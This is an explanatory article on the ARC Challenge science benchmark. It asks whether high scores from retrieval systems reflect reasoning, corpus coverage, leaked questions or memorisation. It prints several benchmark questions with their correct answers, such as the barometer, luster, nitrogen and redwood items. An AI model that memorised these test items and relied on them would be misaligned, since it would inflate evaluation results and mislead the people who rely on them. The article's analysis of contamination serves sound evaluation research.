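# Reasoning or corpus coverage: how to read high scores on the ARC Challenge when a system retrieves text

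## The exam questions, the corpus and the ways to get an answer right

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, is a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions for testing question-answering software. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, released it in 2018. The questions come from school exams for grades 3 to 9 (ages about 8 to 13). ARC is unrelated to ARC-AGI, the abstract puzzle test introduced by François Chollet in 2019 and described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*.

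*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced ARC, lists 21 sources for the questions. Most of the sources are US state exams. Massachusetts supplied 632 questions and New York's Regents exams 525. Another 211 came from TIMSS, an international assessment of school pupils. But 5,128 questions, about two thirds of the total, came from a single unnamed content partner, so outsiders cannot easily check where else those questions have appeared.

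All the questions are in English and none needs a diagram. AI2's download page (2018) gives a sample question from the 2000 Massachusetts exam, which asks which technology is the most recent: the cellular telephone, the television, the refrigerator or the airplane. The data file includes the letter of the correct answer with each question. Questions have three to five options, usually four, and random guessing scores 25.02%.

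Clark and colleagues split the collection in two. The Challenge Set holds the 2,590 questions that two simple programs, one based on text search and one on word co-occurrence, both answered wrongly. The other 5,197 make up the Easy Set. The Challenge Set has 1,119 questions for training systems, 299 for tuning them and 1,172 for testing them.

AI2 released the ARC Corpus with the questions. It contains 14 million science-related sentences from web pages, dictionary entries and Simple Wikipedia. Using it is optional, and a system may search any other text instead. A retrieval corpus is any body of text that a system searches when it answers, from the ARC Corpus to the live web.

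In 2018 the best system that Clark and colleagues tried on the Challenge Set scored 27.11%, which is within the margin of error of guessing. Scores are now close to 100%. In its report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA compared five large language models on the Challenge Set. Each model read 25 solved examples and then the question, with no retrieved text. They scored between 95.2% and 97.4%, which means they got between 31 and 56 of the 1,172 questions wrong.

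The closed-book score is a model's accuracy without retrieved text. A closed-book score this high complicates any claim about a system that retrieves text. If such a system gets 96%, the corpus may have supplied the answers, supplied the facts from which the model worked them out, or contributed nothing that mattered.

### How a system answers with retrieved text

Retrieval-augmented question answering adds a search step before a language model answers. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe one of the simplest versions in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*. They built it for harder exams than ARC, such as graduate-level science and competition mathematics, but it would work the same way on school questions.

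Some of the work happens before any question arrives. The researchers cut their documents into passages of 256 words. A program known as an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar matters get similar vectors. Answering a question takes four steps:

1. The encoder turns the question into a vector **q** of the same kind. This is the query.
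2. The search program ranks the passages by the inner product **q** · **p**: it multiplies the question's vector and the passage's vector number by number and adds up the results. It keeps the few passages with the highest totals, three or ten in most of the experiments.
3. The system pastes these passages in front of the question in reverse order, so that the best one stands closest to the question.
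4. The language model reads the whole and produces an answer. On ARC that means choosing an option.

Lyu and colleagues had 1.9 billion passages, too many to compare exactly with every query. So a fast approximate search selects a shortlist of perhaps 100 to 1,000 passages, and a slower exact comparison picks the final few.

Other designs change the query. Several of the 2018 baselines on ARC joined the question to each option in turn, searched for the resulting statement and chose the option with the best support. Clark and colleagues thought this method partly explained the poor scores. It favours sentences that closely resemble the question over those that each match only part of it but together explain the answer. Newer "deep research" agents search repeatedly, usually on the live web. After each search, they read some results, open a page and reason about what is still missing.

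All of these designs rank text higher when it resembles the question. If the retrieval corpus contains a copy of an exam question, an ordinary search program working as intended will therefore tend to rank that copy first.

### Five routes to a right answer

A leaked question is a copy or close paraphrase of the exam question in the retrieval corpus. If the answer is there too, the model only has to copy it, which is the shortest route to a right answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a medical exam, not from ARC. An agent called Tongyi Deep Research was partway through its own reasoning when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the question and its answer. It abandoned that reasoning and gave the answer from the page. The paper puts pages that contain the question without the answer in a separate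 class. Such a page can narrow the search, for instance by leading to the article that an examiner based the question on, but the agent still has to work out which option is right.

A corpus can also give the answer without containing any exam material. A question that Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, take from ARC shows how. It asks how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another, and offers four conversions:

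- chemical energy into kinetic energy
- solar energy into chemical energy
- wind energy into heat energy
- mechanical energy into solar energy

Suppose the search returns a statement that trees change solar energy into chemical energy. This is a stated answer, a sentence that gives the answer outright and is not copied from an exam. The model only has to match "trees" with "giant redwood trees" and the energy conversion in the sentence with the one in the correct option. Boratko and colleagues class this as linguistic matching.

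Now suppose the corpus has no such sentence about trees. It has one about plants, which change solar energy into chemical energy, and another, perhaps from a different document, that classifies trees as plants. To pick the right option, the model has to combine the two and infer that the sentence about plants applies to redwoods, which are trees. These are supporting facts, meaning sentences that together justify the right answer although none of them states it. Joining them is a two-step inference, which the field calls "multi-hop" reasoning.

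One Challenge Set question asks what will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the correct option is competition for food. Clark and colleagues found few sentences in the ARC Corpus that connect the two directly, but they found several in which competition is a threat to a species and others in which a threat triggers fight or flight. The link between these sentences is looser than in the redwood example, because a threat to a species' survival is not quite the same as an immediate threat to an individual animal.

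A fourth route is to answer from what the language model learned in training, without using the retrieved text. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, hold a great deal of school science, which accounts for the closed-book scores of 95% and more. This route includes several others. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorisation, the near-exact reproduction of a training text, from what they call comprehension, learned associations that survive rewording, and both from reasoning. They argue that a reasoning test becomes a memory test if its questions were in the training data. Training on large numbers of similar questions can have a milder effect of this kind, just as a person who has practised three problems of one type may still have to think about the next, but after 10,000 hardly has to. ARC's questions and answers have been public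 since 2018, so any recent model may have met them in training.

A system can also answer correctly without retrieved text or knowledge of science by using an option clue, which is a feature of the answer options that favours the right one even if the question isn't read. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to write science questions and found that the workers had put the right answer first in 69% of them. The researchers removed this clue by shuffling the options. ARC's questions come from professional examiners and may contain fewer such clues. A system that guesses at random will also get about one question in four right.

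The routes can also overlap. A model may retrieve the sentence about plants while its weights already hold the fact about trees, or even the exam question, and it prints the same letter in each case. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that accuracy scores in general cannot distinguish a memorised answer from one that the model reasoned out.

### What "needs reasoning" describes

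With one particular sentence in the corpus, a solver could answer the redwood question above by matching words, but without that sentence it had to make an inference. Boratko and colleagues conclude more generally that the knowledge available to a solver determines the kind of reasoning it will use. Whether a question needs reasoning therefore depends on the corpus as well as the question.

A working definition of reasoning for exams of this kind should take the available text into account. Reasoning is combining facts, or applying them to a new case, when no available text states the answer. Some definitions are stricter. Nwadike and colleagues require a search in which the system chooses each next step, and when to stop, based on what it has found so far. Checking this means examining the steps as well as the answer. The working definition requires less of the system, and anyone with the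 corpus can check part of it by looking for a sentence that states the answer. For a language model, however, "available text" includes the training data, which outsiders can seldom search. The boundary between recall and reasoning is also not sharp. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* treats them as two ends of a continuum, according to how much a model has to transform the information it starts from. On that view, the redwood question's place on the continuum changes with the corpus.

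A question can also become easier to answer by search after the exam is written. Clark and colleagues used another Challenge Set question, which asks what property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it, to explain why simple search fails. The answer is luster, and they observed that no sentence on the web had the form "luster can be determined by looking at something". They then published the question online in their paper with the right option marked, so a system that searches the live web could find the answer without making the inference.

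Question writers face the same difficulty when they try to write questions that require reasoning. HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, was meant to make systems combine several paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a model to answer from one paragraph at a time. It scored 67 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap, close to the best systems designed to use several paragraphs. People who did not get all the necessary paragraphs still answered over 80% of the questions. Often the facts were redundant, or the question asked for such a specific type of thing that only one candidate fit. This evidence is about HotpotQA, not ARC, but these shortcuts don't depend on the subject matter.

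People find it hard to agree on what a question requires, even with a shared corpus. Boratko and colleagues had at least three annotators label each of 192 Challenge Set questions while viewing search results from the ARC Corpus. All of a question's annotators agreed on the main type of knowledge it required in 64 cases, and on the main type of reasoning in only 27. At least one annotator chose "multi-hop" for 45 questions, a majority chose it for six, and no question received that label from every annotator. Some of this disagreement may be about which of two labels to put first. Still, careful readers are likely to arrive at different figures for the share of ARC that "requires multi-step reasoning".

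### Why coverage is not cheating

Coverage is the share of questions for which the retrieval corpus holds useful text. There are four levels of usefulness: text on the topic, supporting facts, a stated answer, or a leaked question. A coverage figure means little until one knows which level it refers to. Clark and colleagues estimate that the ARC Corpus mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge Set, which does not mean that it states 95% of the answers.

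A corpus can reasonably contain most of the facts that support the answers. Schools set open-book exams to find out whether pupils can use what is in the book. Mihaylov and colleagues modelled OpenBookQA on these exams, with 5,957 questions and a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts. One question asks whether a pair of jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat would let the most heat through. The book contains the fact that metal conducts heat, but the pupil or program also has to know that steel is a metal and combine the two facts. When the researchers gave a 2018 model both the fact from the book and the missing piece of common knowledge, it got 76% right, against about 92% for people. Current models are far stronger, but the result shows that a system can be given the facts it needs and still fail to answer correctly.

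ARC is also open-book by design. It is meant to test knowledge and reasoning together, and it comes with a corpus of 14 million sentences to help people get started. A system that finds the right sentences in that corpus has done part of the intended task.

The dispute is about what a score shows. Suppose a system that searches the web gets 96% on the Challenge Set. It may be an excellent homework helper, since a pupil has no reason to care whether it derived an answer or looked it up. A developer who predicts that it will do as well on next year's exam can count answers it found stated in the text and answers it derived from supporting facts, because next year's questions will draw on the same science. But the developer has to exclude leaked and memorised questions, because next year's will not be online yet. A claim that the system reasons requires excluding the stated answers too.

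## What the Challenge Set filter removed and what it left

When AI2 built the Challenge Set, it tried to exclude questions whose answers are stated in text. Clark and colleagues observed that simple programs can answer large parts of exams written for people by matching words. Progress on a mixed exam may then come almost entirely from the easy questions, and a single overall score hides this. So they kept only the questions that both of their simple programs, or solvers, had got wrong.

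Both solvers came from an earlier AI2 system that Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2016) described in *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions*. The full system, which also had a component that drew simple inferences from a knowledge base, scored 71.3% on New York's fourth-grade science exams.

### How the two solvers choose an option

Both solvers use the Waterloo corpus, a 280 GB collection of web text with about 50 billion tokens (roughly, words). The retrieval solver looks for a sentence that states one of the options outright. It takes the options one at a time:

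1. It joins the question and the option into one string and sends this to Elasticsearch, a standard search engine, as a query.
2. It takes the best-ranked sentence that shares at least one content word with the question and at least one with the option. Words such as "the" and "of" do not count.
3. It gives the option the search engine's score for that sentence.

The solver picks the option with the highest score. It scores each option on only one sentence, so it cannot combine facts from different sentences. It also cannot check what a sentence means. A sentence that denies a statement can score about as well as one that affirms it, because the two share most of their words.

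The co-occurrence solver measures how strongly the words of the question are associated with the words of each option. Its measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here *x* is a word or short phrase from the question and *y* is one from the option. The numerator is the probability that both occur within the same 10-word stretch of the corpus. The denominator is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. A pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0. For *x* and *y*, the solver uses single words, runs of two or three words, and pairs of words with a gap between them. For each option, it averages the PMI over every pairing of a question phrase with an option phrase, then picks the option with the highest average.

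Suppose a question asks what a barometer measures in the air, and only the words "barometer" and "air" matter. In this example's invented figures, "barometer" occurs in one of every 100,000 ten-word stretches of text, "air" in one of every 500, "pressure" in one of every 1,000 and "humidity" in one of every 10,000.

| Pair | Together if unrelated | Together in the corpus | Ratio | PMI (natural log) |
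|---|---|---|---|---|
| barometer, pressure | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500,000 | 200 | 5.3 |
| air, pressure | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 10 | 2.3 |
| barometer, humidity | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 50 million | 20 | 3.0 |
| air, humidity | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 250,000 | 20 | 3.0 |

"Pressure" averages 3.8 and "humidity" 3.0, so the solver answers "pressure". In this example "air" is more closely associated with "humidity", but the strong link between "barometer" and "pressure" outweighs that.

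### The barometer and the mineral

Clark and colleagues illustrate what the filter removed with a real question that asks which property of air a barometer measures: speed, pressure, humidity or temperature. The retrieval solver found several sentences that give the answer, such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer." The co-occurrence solver also got it right, because "barometer" and "pressure" appear together unusually often. Either correct answer would have been enough to put the question in the Easy Set.

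The filter left in the Challenge Set a question about which property of a mineral one can determine just by looking (the answer is luster). The retrieval solver failed because no sentence in its corpus stated the answer. The co-occurrence solver failed because "mineral" appears unusually often near two of the wrong options, "mass" and "hardness".

A pupil can answer the barometer question just by recalling what a barometer is for, but one who knows that luster is the way a surface shines must still make a small inference connecting shining with looking. So the filter separated recall from inference in this pair, as AI2 hoped it would.

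The filter can also remove questions by chance. A solver with no useful evidence still picks an option, and it is right about one time in four. If both solvers guessed independently, at least one would be right 44% of the time, and the question would go to the Easy Set however much reasoning it needed. The real solvers do not guess at random, so 44% is only an illustration, but the Easy Set probably contains a fair number of questions that a solver got right by luck.

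### The 2018 scores

Clark and colleagues then tested the two solvers and several others on the 1,172 Challenge and 2,376 Easy test questions.

| Solver | How it chooses an option | Challenge (%) | Easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, Waterloo corpus | Best-matching sentence | 1.02 | 74.48 |
| Co-occurrence, Waterloo corpus | Highest average PMI | 2.03 | 77.82 |
| Retrieval, ARC Corpus | Best-matching sentence | 20.26 | 62.55 |
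| TupleInference | Matches the question with facts extracted from retrieved sentences | 23.83 | 60.81 |
| DecompAttn | Neural network that judges whether a retrieved sentence implies the option | 24.34 | 58.27 |
| Guessing | Treats all options as equally good | 25.02 | 25.02 |
| DGEM-OpenIE | Version of DGEM without proprietary software | 26.41 | 57.45 |
| BiDAF | Neural network that marks a phrase in the retrieved text | 26.54 | 50.11 |
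| TableILP | Reasons over tables of science facts | 26.97 | 36.15 |
| DGEM | Like DecompAttn, but also uses the structure of the statement | 27.11 | 58.97 |

The scores of 1.02% and 2.03% follow from the definition of the Challenge Set, so they are not evidence that its questions are hard. They are above zero only because of ties. A solver that rated *k* options equally, including the right one, received 1/*k* of a point, and Clark and colleagues kept these questions in the Challenge Set. The retrieval solver's 1.02% amounts to about 12 points, which 24 two-way ties would produce. The definition also inflates the two solvers' Easy scores, since the Easy Set consists of questions that at least one of them got right. Over the whole test, each solver answered only about half the questions correctly.

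The result with the ARC Corpus is more informative because only the text changed, not the search method. Weighted by the number of questions, the retrieval solver got 50% of the whole test right with the Waterloo corpus and 49% with the ARC Corpus, but the gap between its Easy and Challenge scores shrank from 73 points to 42. Those 31 points came from selecting the questions by this solver's own results on the Waterloo corpus. If AI2 had filtered with the ARC Corpus, many questions would have ended up in the other set.

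The 20.26% is also lower than guessing, by more than the 2.5-point margin of error. Clark and colleagues point out that a corpus of random strings would have given about 25%. They think the solver scored lower probably because the ARC Corpus contains misleading text similar to the text that led the solver to wrong options in the Waterloo corpus, so it repeated some of its mistakes.

The remaining baselines scored between 23.83% and 27.11%, all within the margin of error of guessing. Nearly all of them start with the same kind of search as the retrieval solver, so the filter in effect selected questions on which that search tends to fail.

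TableILP does not use that step. It did no better on the Challenge Set than the systems that depend on search, but its score fell only nine points from Easy to Challenge, while theirs fell between 24 and 37. This fits the view that much of what made the questions hard in 2018 was specific to search. It is weak evidence, though, because TableILP's tables covered little of the science and its Easy score was already so low that it could not fall much further.

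### Whether a failed search means that a question needs reasoning

Many researchers treat the Challenge Set as a reasoning test. *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models* (2018) described its questions as more complex than the mostly factual ones in the Easy Set. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) still lists it under the heading "Reasoning-Intensive Benchmark". *MIRA* (2026), a paper on language model design, more cautiously defines it as the questions that both baselines answered incorrectly.

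Clark and colleagues acknowledged that their definition "only approximates the informal goal" of a hard question, but defended it as a practical filter because other baselines also scored poorly. That defence is partly circular, since most of those baselines share the retrieval solver's weakness.

The Challenge and Easy Sets have a similar mix of grade levels. Grade 8, for example, accounts for 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set. Grade level is a crude measure of difficulty, because every grade's exam mixes easy and difficult questions, but these figures give no sign that the filter selected what examiners consider advanced material.

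Some Challenge questions ask for a single fact. Clark and colleagues' examples include which element makes up most of the air we breathe (nitrogen) and what a worldwide increase in temperature is called (global warming). School textbooks state both answers. The solvers may have failed because a wrong option in each question is also closely tied to the wording. People write a great deal about breathing oxygen, and about temperature and the greenhouse effect.

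In other cases relevant text existed, but the search was too weak to find it. Boratko and colleagues ran a similar Elasticsearch program on the ARC Corpus, and it often returned irrelevant results. When their annotators reworded the query, the results improved considerably. For one question, an annotator searched for "metals are solid at room temperatures" and found the sentences needed to answer it.

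They then tested how much this mattered, using 47 questions for which annotators had marked relevant sentences. DrQA, a 2017 program that answers by copying a phrase from the text it receives, got seven right with the sentences from the ordinary search and 27 right with the annotators' sentences. A program that copies phrases can do little reasoning, so the search had been the main obstacle for many of the 20 extra questions. The result probably overstates what better search software could have achieved, because the annotators could look up the right option before they searched. The 47 questions were also not a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for the whole Challenge Set.

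Software can do some of this rewording. *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge* (Musa, 2019) presents a system that uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to rewrite each question into better queries. The system outperformed several strong baselines on ARC.

Two studies of wrong answers also found that helpful text was often missing. In *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models*, about half of the errors on a sample of Challenge questions occurred because the search and the knowledge base had supplied nothing helpful. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) examined 30 randomly chosen errors by AI2's later system Aristo on a mixture of Easy, Challenge and Regents questions. No retrieved sentence supported the right answer in 17 of the errors, and the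 sentences supported it well in only four.

One of these four errors shows that a system can also fail after retrieving the answer. The question asked for the best unit for distances between Earth and other solar systems. Aristo had retrieved a sentence saying that distances to the stars are often measured in light-years, but it chose astronomical units, which another sentence gave as the unit for distances *within* the solar system.

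Neither study establishes whether the missing text was absent from the corpus or the search failed to find it. Both covered only errors, so they do not show how often the systems answered correctly without any supporting text.

Differences in wording can also make a search fail. In one Challenge question, the correct description of a mineral is "a natural substance that makes up rocks". A textbook might say that rocks consist of minerals, which are solids that form in nature. A reader would see that the two agree, but they share few words. Modern encoders compare passages by meaning, so they should find more of these matches than Elasticsearch did in 2018.

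A better corpus can also remove the need for inference, as with the redwood question. A geology page that lists luster among the properties visible to the eye would remove that need for the mineral question. The filter tested each question only against the Waterloo corpus, so its results may not hold for a different corpus, especially today's web, which also contains copies of ARC questions.

The filter still removed many questions whose answers appear almost word for word in ordinary web text, so it probably raised the proportion that require some inference. One remaining question describes a student whose bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one and asks why. To answer it, a pupil has to apply a general fact about friction to a particular situation. The filter cannot show how many of the 2,590 questions are like this one and how many are like the nitrogen question.

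### Asking people what reasoning each question needs

Boratko and colleagues tried to find out by having ten annotators from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and IBM Research label the questions. The annotators chose from seven types of knowledge, such as basic facts, definitions and causes, and nine types of reasoning. They based the reasoning labels on what "a competent student with access to Wikipedia" would need. They could give several labels, ranked by importance. The table shows how often they ranked each reasoning type first across the 192 questions.

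| Main type of reasoning | What it involves | At least one annotator | Majority | All annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Extrapolating from a single fact | 80 | 22 | 4 |
| Question logic | A question that makes no sense without its options, such as picking the odd one out | 78 | 33 | 2 |
| Linguistic matching | Aligning the question with the wording of a retrieved text | 66 | 31 | 8 |
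| Hypothetical | Applying abstract facts to a described situation | 62 | 21 | 6 |
| Comparison | Comparing things on one or more dimensions | 46 | 13 | 3 |
| Multi-hop | Combining at least two pieces of evidence | 45 | 6 | 0 |
| Physical model | Working out a spatial or physical relationship | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Algebraic | Calculating | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Analogy | Recognising a stated analogy | 4 | 1 | 1 |

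Boratko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P*ₒ is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same question the same main label. *P*ₑ is the share expected to do so if annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

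For types of knowledge they report a kappa of 0.342, which researchers commonly call fair agreement. For types of reasoning they report −0.683, and they conclude that the annotators did not agree more than chance would predict. The minus sign is not an isolated misprint, since it appears in the text and the table of both this paper and a companion paper, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), *An Interface for Annotating Science Questions*.

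The figure is still almost certainly wrong, because it does not fit the published counts. With three annotators per question, those counts are enough to recalculate kappa. Doing so gives exactly the published 0.342 for knowledge types but about +0.21 for reasoning types. Even if no two annotators had ever agreed on a reasoning type, these proportions of labels could not have produced a kappa below about −0.18. Annotators agreed on reasoning types somewhat more than chance would predict, with pairs choosing the same main type 33% of the time against 15% expected. Agreement was higher on knowledge types, at 50% against 23% expected.

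With agreement this weak, the labels give only a rough idea of what the filter left. Most annotators considered linguistic matching, or recognising the answer in different words, the main requirement for 31 of the 192 questions (16%). The share in the whole Challenge Set is probably higher, because the instructions gave every other type except multi-hop precedence over linguistic matching. The same instruction lowers the multi-hop count, so more questions than the table shows may require combining evidence in addition to something else.

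The labels did not predict which questions the systems of 2018 would get right. Text search correctly answered 10 of the 38 questions whose top-ranked label was linguistic matching and four of the 19 whose top-ranked label was multi-hop. DGEM scored 32.9% on the multi-hop questions and 29.6% on the matching questions. These groups are too small for such differences to mean much. If multi-step inference had been the main obstacle, the systems should have done clearly better on the questions that only required matching, but they scored close to chance on those too.

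## How much of the exam the ARC Corpus covers

The ARC Corpus holds 1.4 GB of text, about 1/200 the size of the Waterloo corpus used to filter questions for the Challenge Set. But AI2 chose the text for its subject matter, so it may contain most of the science that the exam requires. How well a system can score by looking up answers depends on whether the answers also appear there explicitly.

### How AI2 built the corpus

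Clark and colleagues wrote about 100 query templates by hand for 80 science topics taught in US elementary and middle schools. Each template had at least one slot for a term. The topic "celestial phenomena" had two templates, "[term] astronomy" and "[term] astrophysics", which produced 720 queries from a list of 360 astronomical terms. A program sent every query to a major search engine, collected the top few documents for each, removed duplicates, kept only the text and split it into sentences.

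The researchers then added AristoMini, an older AI2 corpus. It contains dictionary definitions from Wiktionary, science articles from Simple Wikipedia and other science sentences from the web.

The search queries used to build the corpus came from the curriculum, not the exam questions, so the corpus covers a question only if pages on its topic happen to include the facts needed to answer it. Exam material can still get in, because a search for a school science term can easily return a page of practice questions.

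Clark and colleagues informally checked a random sample of 805 collected documents and judged about 75% relevant to science. That figure covers only the web documents, not AristoMini, which was added later, and it does not measure how many questions the documents help answer. Splitting documents into sentences also loses information. A page might name luster in one sentence and explain in the next that "it" is visible to the eye. The corpus stores these as separate entries, so the second does not show that "it" means luster.

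### What the published figures measure

The ARC paper gives three figures on the corpus. The table lists them from the weakest kind of coverage to the strongest.

| What the corpus contains | Figure in the ARC paper |
|---|---|
| The words used in the questions | 99.8% of the vocabulary |
| Text on a question's topic | No count of questions; about 75% of sampled documents relevant to science |
| Knowledge relevant to a question | About 95% of Challenge questions |
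| Supporting facts that together justify the answer | None |
| A stated answer | None |
| A leaked question | None |

The vocabulary figure is the most exact measure of coverage, but it is also the least useful. The questions use 6,329 distinct words, counting different forms of a word as one. Clark and colleagues found only 11 missing from the corpus, mainly names such as LaKeisha and Hypergrow. A good dictionary would probably contain nearly as many of the words. A corpus could contain "mineral", "luster" and "looking" in three unrelated sentences and not help answer the luster question.

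The 95% figure comes from what Clark and colleagues call an "informal, sampled analysis" of randomly chosen questions. The paper does not give the sample size, a criterion for "relevant" or the number of judges. Unlike later readers, Clark and colleagues concluded only that the corpus has text relevant to most of the questions and gives researchers a starting point.

Later papers made the claim stronger. Boratko and colleagues wrote that the analysis suggests 95% of the questions "can be answered" with the corpus. Musa repeated this in one passage, but wrote in another that the corpus is estimated "to contain the answers" to 95% of the questions. Anyone who reads only the last version would conclude that ARC is a lookup test, which the original analysis does not support. There seems to be no published count of the answers that the ARC Corpus states outright.

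### What counted as relevant

Clark and colleagues illustrate their judgement with three questions, and the evidence for them varies a good deal in strength.

The correct answer to one question is that a rocket's mass stays the same and its weight changes once it escapes Earth's gravitational pull. No sentence in the corpus describes this scenario, but one says that if you went from the Earth to the Moon, your weight would change and your mass would not. A reader only has to replace the person with a rocket and the Moon with space. Annotators might disagree about whether this sentence states the answer or only supports it.

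Another sentence on the list says that astronauts in orbit experience weightlessness. It points to the right option, but for a doubtful reason. Orbiting astronauts float because they are in free fall, and Earth's gravity still pulls on them strongly. A third sentence defines weight as the force due to gravity, and by that definition the astronauts still have weight. Evidently, text can count as relevant without being a sound basis for the answer.

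The evidence for the fight-or-flight question is weaker. It links competition to threats against whole species, then links threats to an individual animal's response. A corpus of 14 million sentences probably also describes seasonal temperatures as a threat to some species, so the same reasoning would probably support "seasonal temperatures", a wrong option. Supporting facts should favour the right option over the others, but the paper doesn't state whether the 95% estimate required this.

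The last question is what distinguishes fungi from other eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The answer is that fungi absorb their nutrients. According to the corpus, fungi do this and animals ingest their food. The corpus also includes the fact that some fungi are multicellular, which rules out the option that fungi are unicellular. But none of the sentences that Clark and colleagues list rules out the option that fungi reproduce sexually. To rule it out, a pupil would have to know that many other eukaryotes also reproduce sexually.

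All three questions illustrate what Clark and colleagues meant by relevant knowledge. If coverage required complete supporting facts, the rocket question would still count as covered, the fungi question might, and the fight-or-flight question probably would not. The share of questions that meet this stricter criterion could therefore be well below 95%.

### The 47-question experiment

Boratko and colleagues gave DrQA sentences that people had marked as relevant, and its score on the 47 questions rose from seven right answers (15%) to 27 (57%). This is the best-known evidence that the corpus holds more than simple search can find. DrQA only copies a phrase from its text, so they counted the option that overlapped most with that phrase as its answer.

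Luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference between the scores, even with such a small sample. The 95% intervals, about 7% to 28% for the first score and 43% to 70% for the second, do not overlap. For the 20 questions that DrQA still got wrong, either the chosen sentences were not enough or the program could not use them.

The experiment provides little evidence about coverage in general, because annotators had already judged all 47 questions to be covered. The number of questions left out is not informative either, because annotators could skip questions and marking sentences was optional.

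Knowing the answer may also have influenced which sentences the annotators chose. Their screen had a button for each option. Clicking it showed whether the option was right and searched the corpus for the last sentence of the question followed by that option. An annotator could find the right option and then mark only sentences that supported it. DrQA would then receive text with many of the right option's words and few of the others', so almost any phrase it copied would match the right option. The ordinary search used the text of all the options, so it also returned sentences that favoured the wrong ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing misleading text. A fairer test would have people choose sentences without seeing the answer, or look equally hard for evidence for every option.

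It is not entirely certain whether these questions came from the Easy Set or the Challenge Set. Musa, a co-author of Boratko's, writes that the experiment used the Easy Set, but Boratko and colleagues say all their annotation work was on the Challenge Set. The scores suggest it was the Challenge Set, because BiDAF, a similar phrase-copying program, scored 50% on the Easy Set with ordinary search, and seven out of 47 would be a surprisingly poor result there.

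Musa's own experiments show that software at the time could achieve little of the gain. His system used a model that judges whether a retrieved sentence implies an option. When it pooled the sentences for all the options and kept the best eight, it scored 25.1% on the Challenge test questions. When it kept the best two for each option, usually eight in total, it scored 31.6%. Of five methods for rewriting the query, the best raised this to only 33.2%, and three scored slightly lower than the original question did. These methods could only select words already in the question, whereas a person can add a new idea, such as that metals are solid at room temperature.

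### Later measurements

The closest thing to a repeat of the 95% estimate is in *Quick and (not so) Dirty* (2019), a paper on software that selects sets of sentences to justify an answer. An outside annotator scored the sets that the software had selected from the ARC Corpus for 70 ARC questions. A set scored 1 if it covered the whole inference from question to answer, ½ if it covered part of it and 0 if it was irrelevant. One set, for a question about how animal cells obtain energy, scored ½ because nothing in it linked "nourishment" to "energy".

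The average was 62.5%, against 55.9% for sentences from an ordinary keyword search. Because partly useful sets earned half a point, the share of questions with complete support could be anywhere from 25%, if all the remaining sets were partly useful, to 62.5%, if none were. The sample had ten questions from each grade from 3 to 9, although 3.5% of ARC's questions are from grade 3 and 41% are from grade 8. An unweighted average may therefore differ from the figure for the whole exam.

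The result is consistent with the 95% estimate because it concerns a few selected sentences, not the whole corpus. It is a rough minimum, because the corpus must hold at least what the software found, and a better search would probably find more.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Reasoning Chains for Multi-hop Science Question Answering*, searched the ARC Corpus twice for each option, adding a sentence from the first search to the query for the second. This method can find a linking fact that shares few words with the question. They also cautioned that a corpus not designed for the questions may lack the relevant facts.

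A larger corpus can be harder to use. Jansen (2018), in *Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs*, took elementary science questions that seemed to need inference and rated how much sentences from different sources would help to explain the answers. He compared two study guides (2,503 sentences in total) with the 848,920 Simple Wikipedia sentences in AristoMini, which are now part of the ARC Corpus. Among sentences that shared one word with the question, he rated 1.7% of those from the study guides as highly useful, compared with 0.1% of those from Simple Wikipedia. He also looked at pairs of sentences that shared words with each other and together linked the question to the answer. Both sentences were highly useful in 3% of the study-guide pairs and 0.04% of the Wikipedia pairs. Current models can read hundreds of sentences and ignore most of them, so the low share of useful sentences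 probably matters less now than in 2018.

*Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models* gives similar evidence that text focused on school science helps. Its system searched about 15 GB of text, of which more than 85% was Wikipedia and the rest was the ARC Corpus and free school science textbooks from the publisher CK-12. The two smaller collections were very useful for accuracy, because much of Wikipedia has nothing to do with school science.

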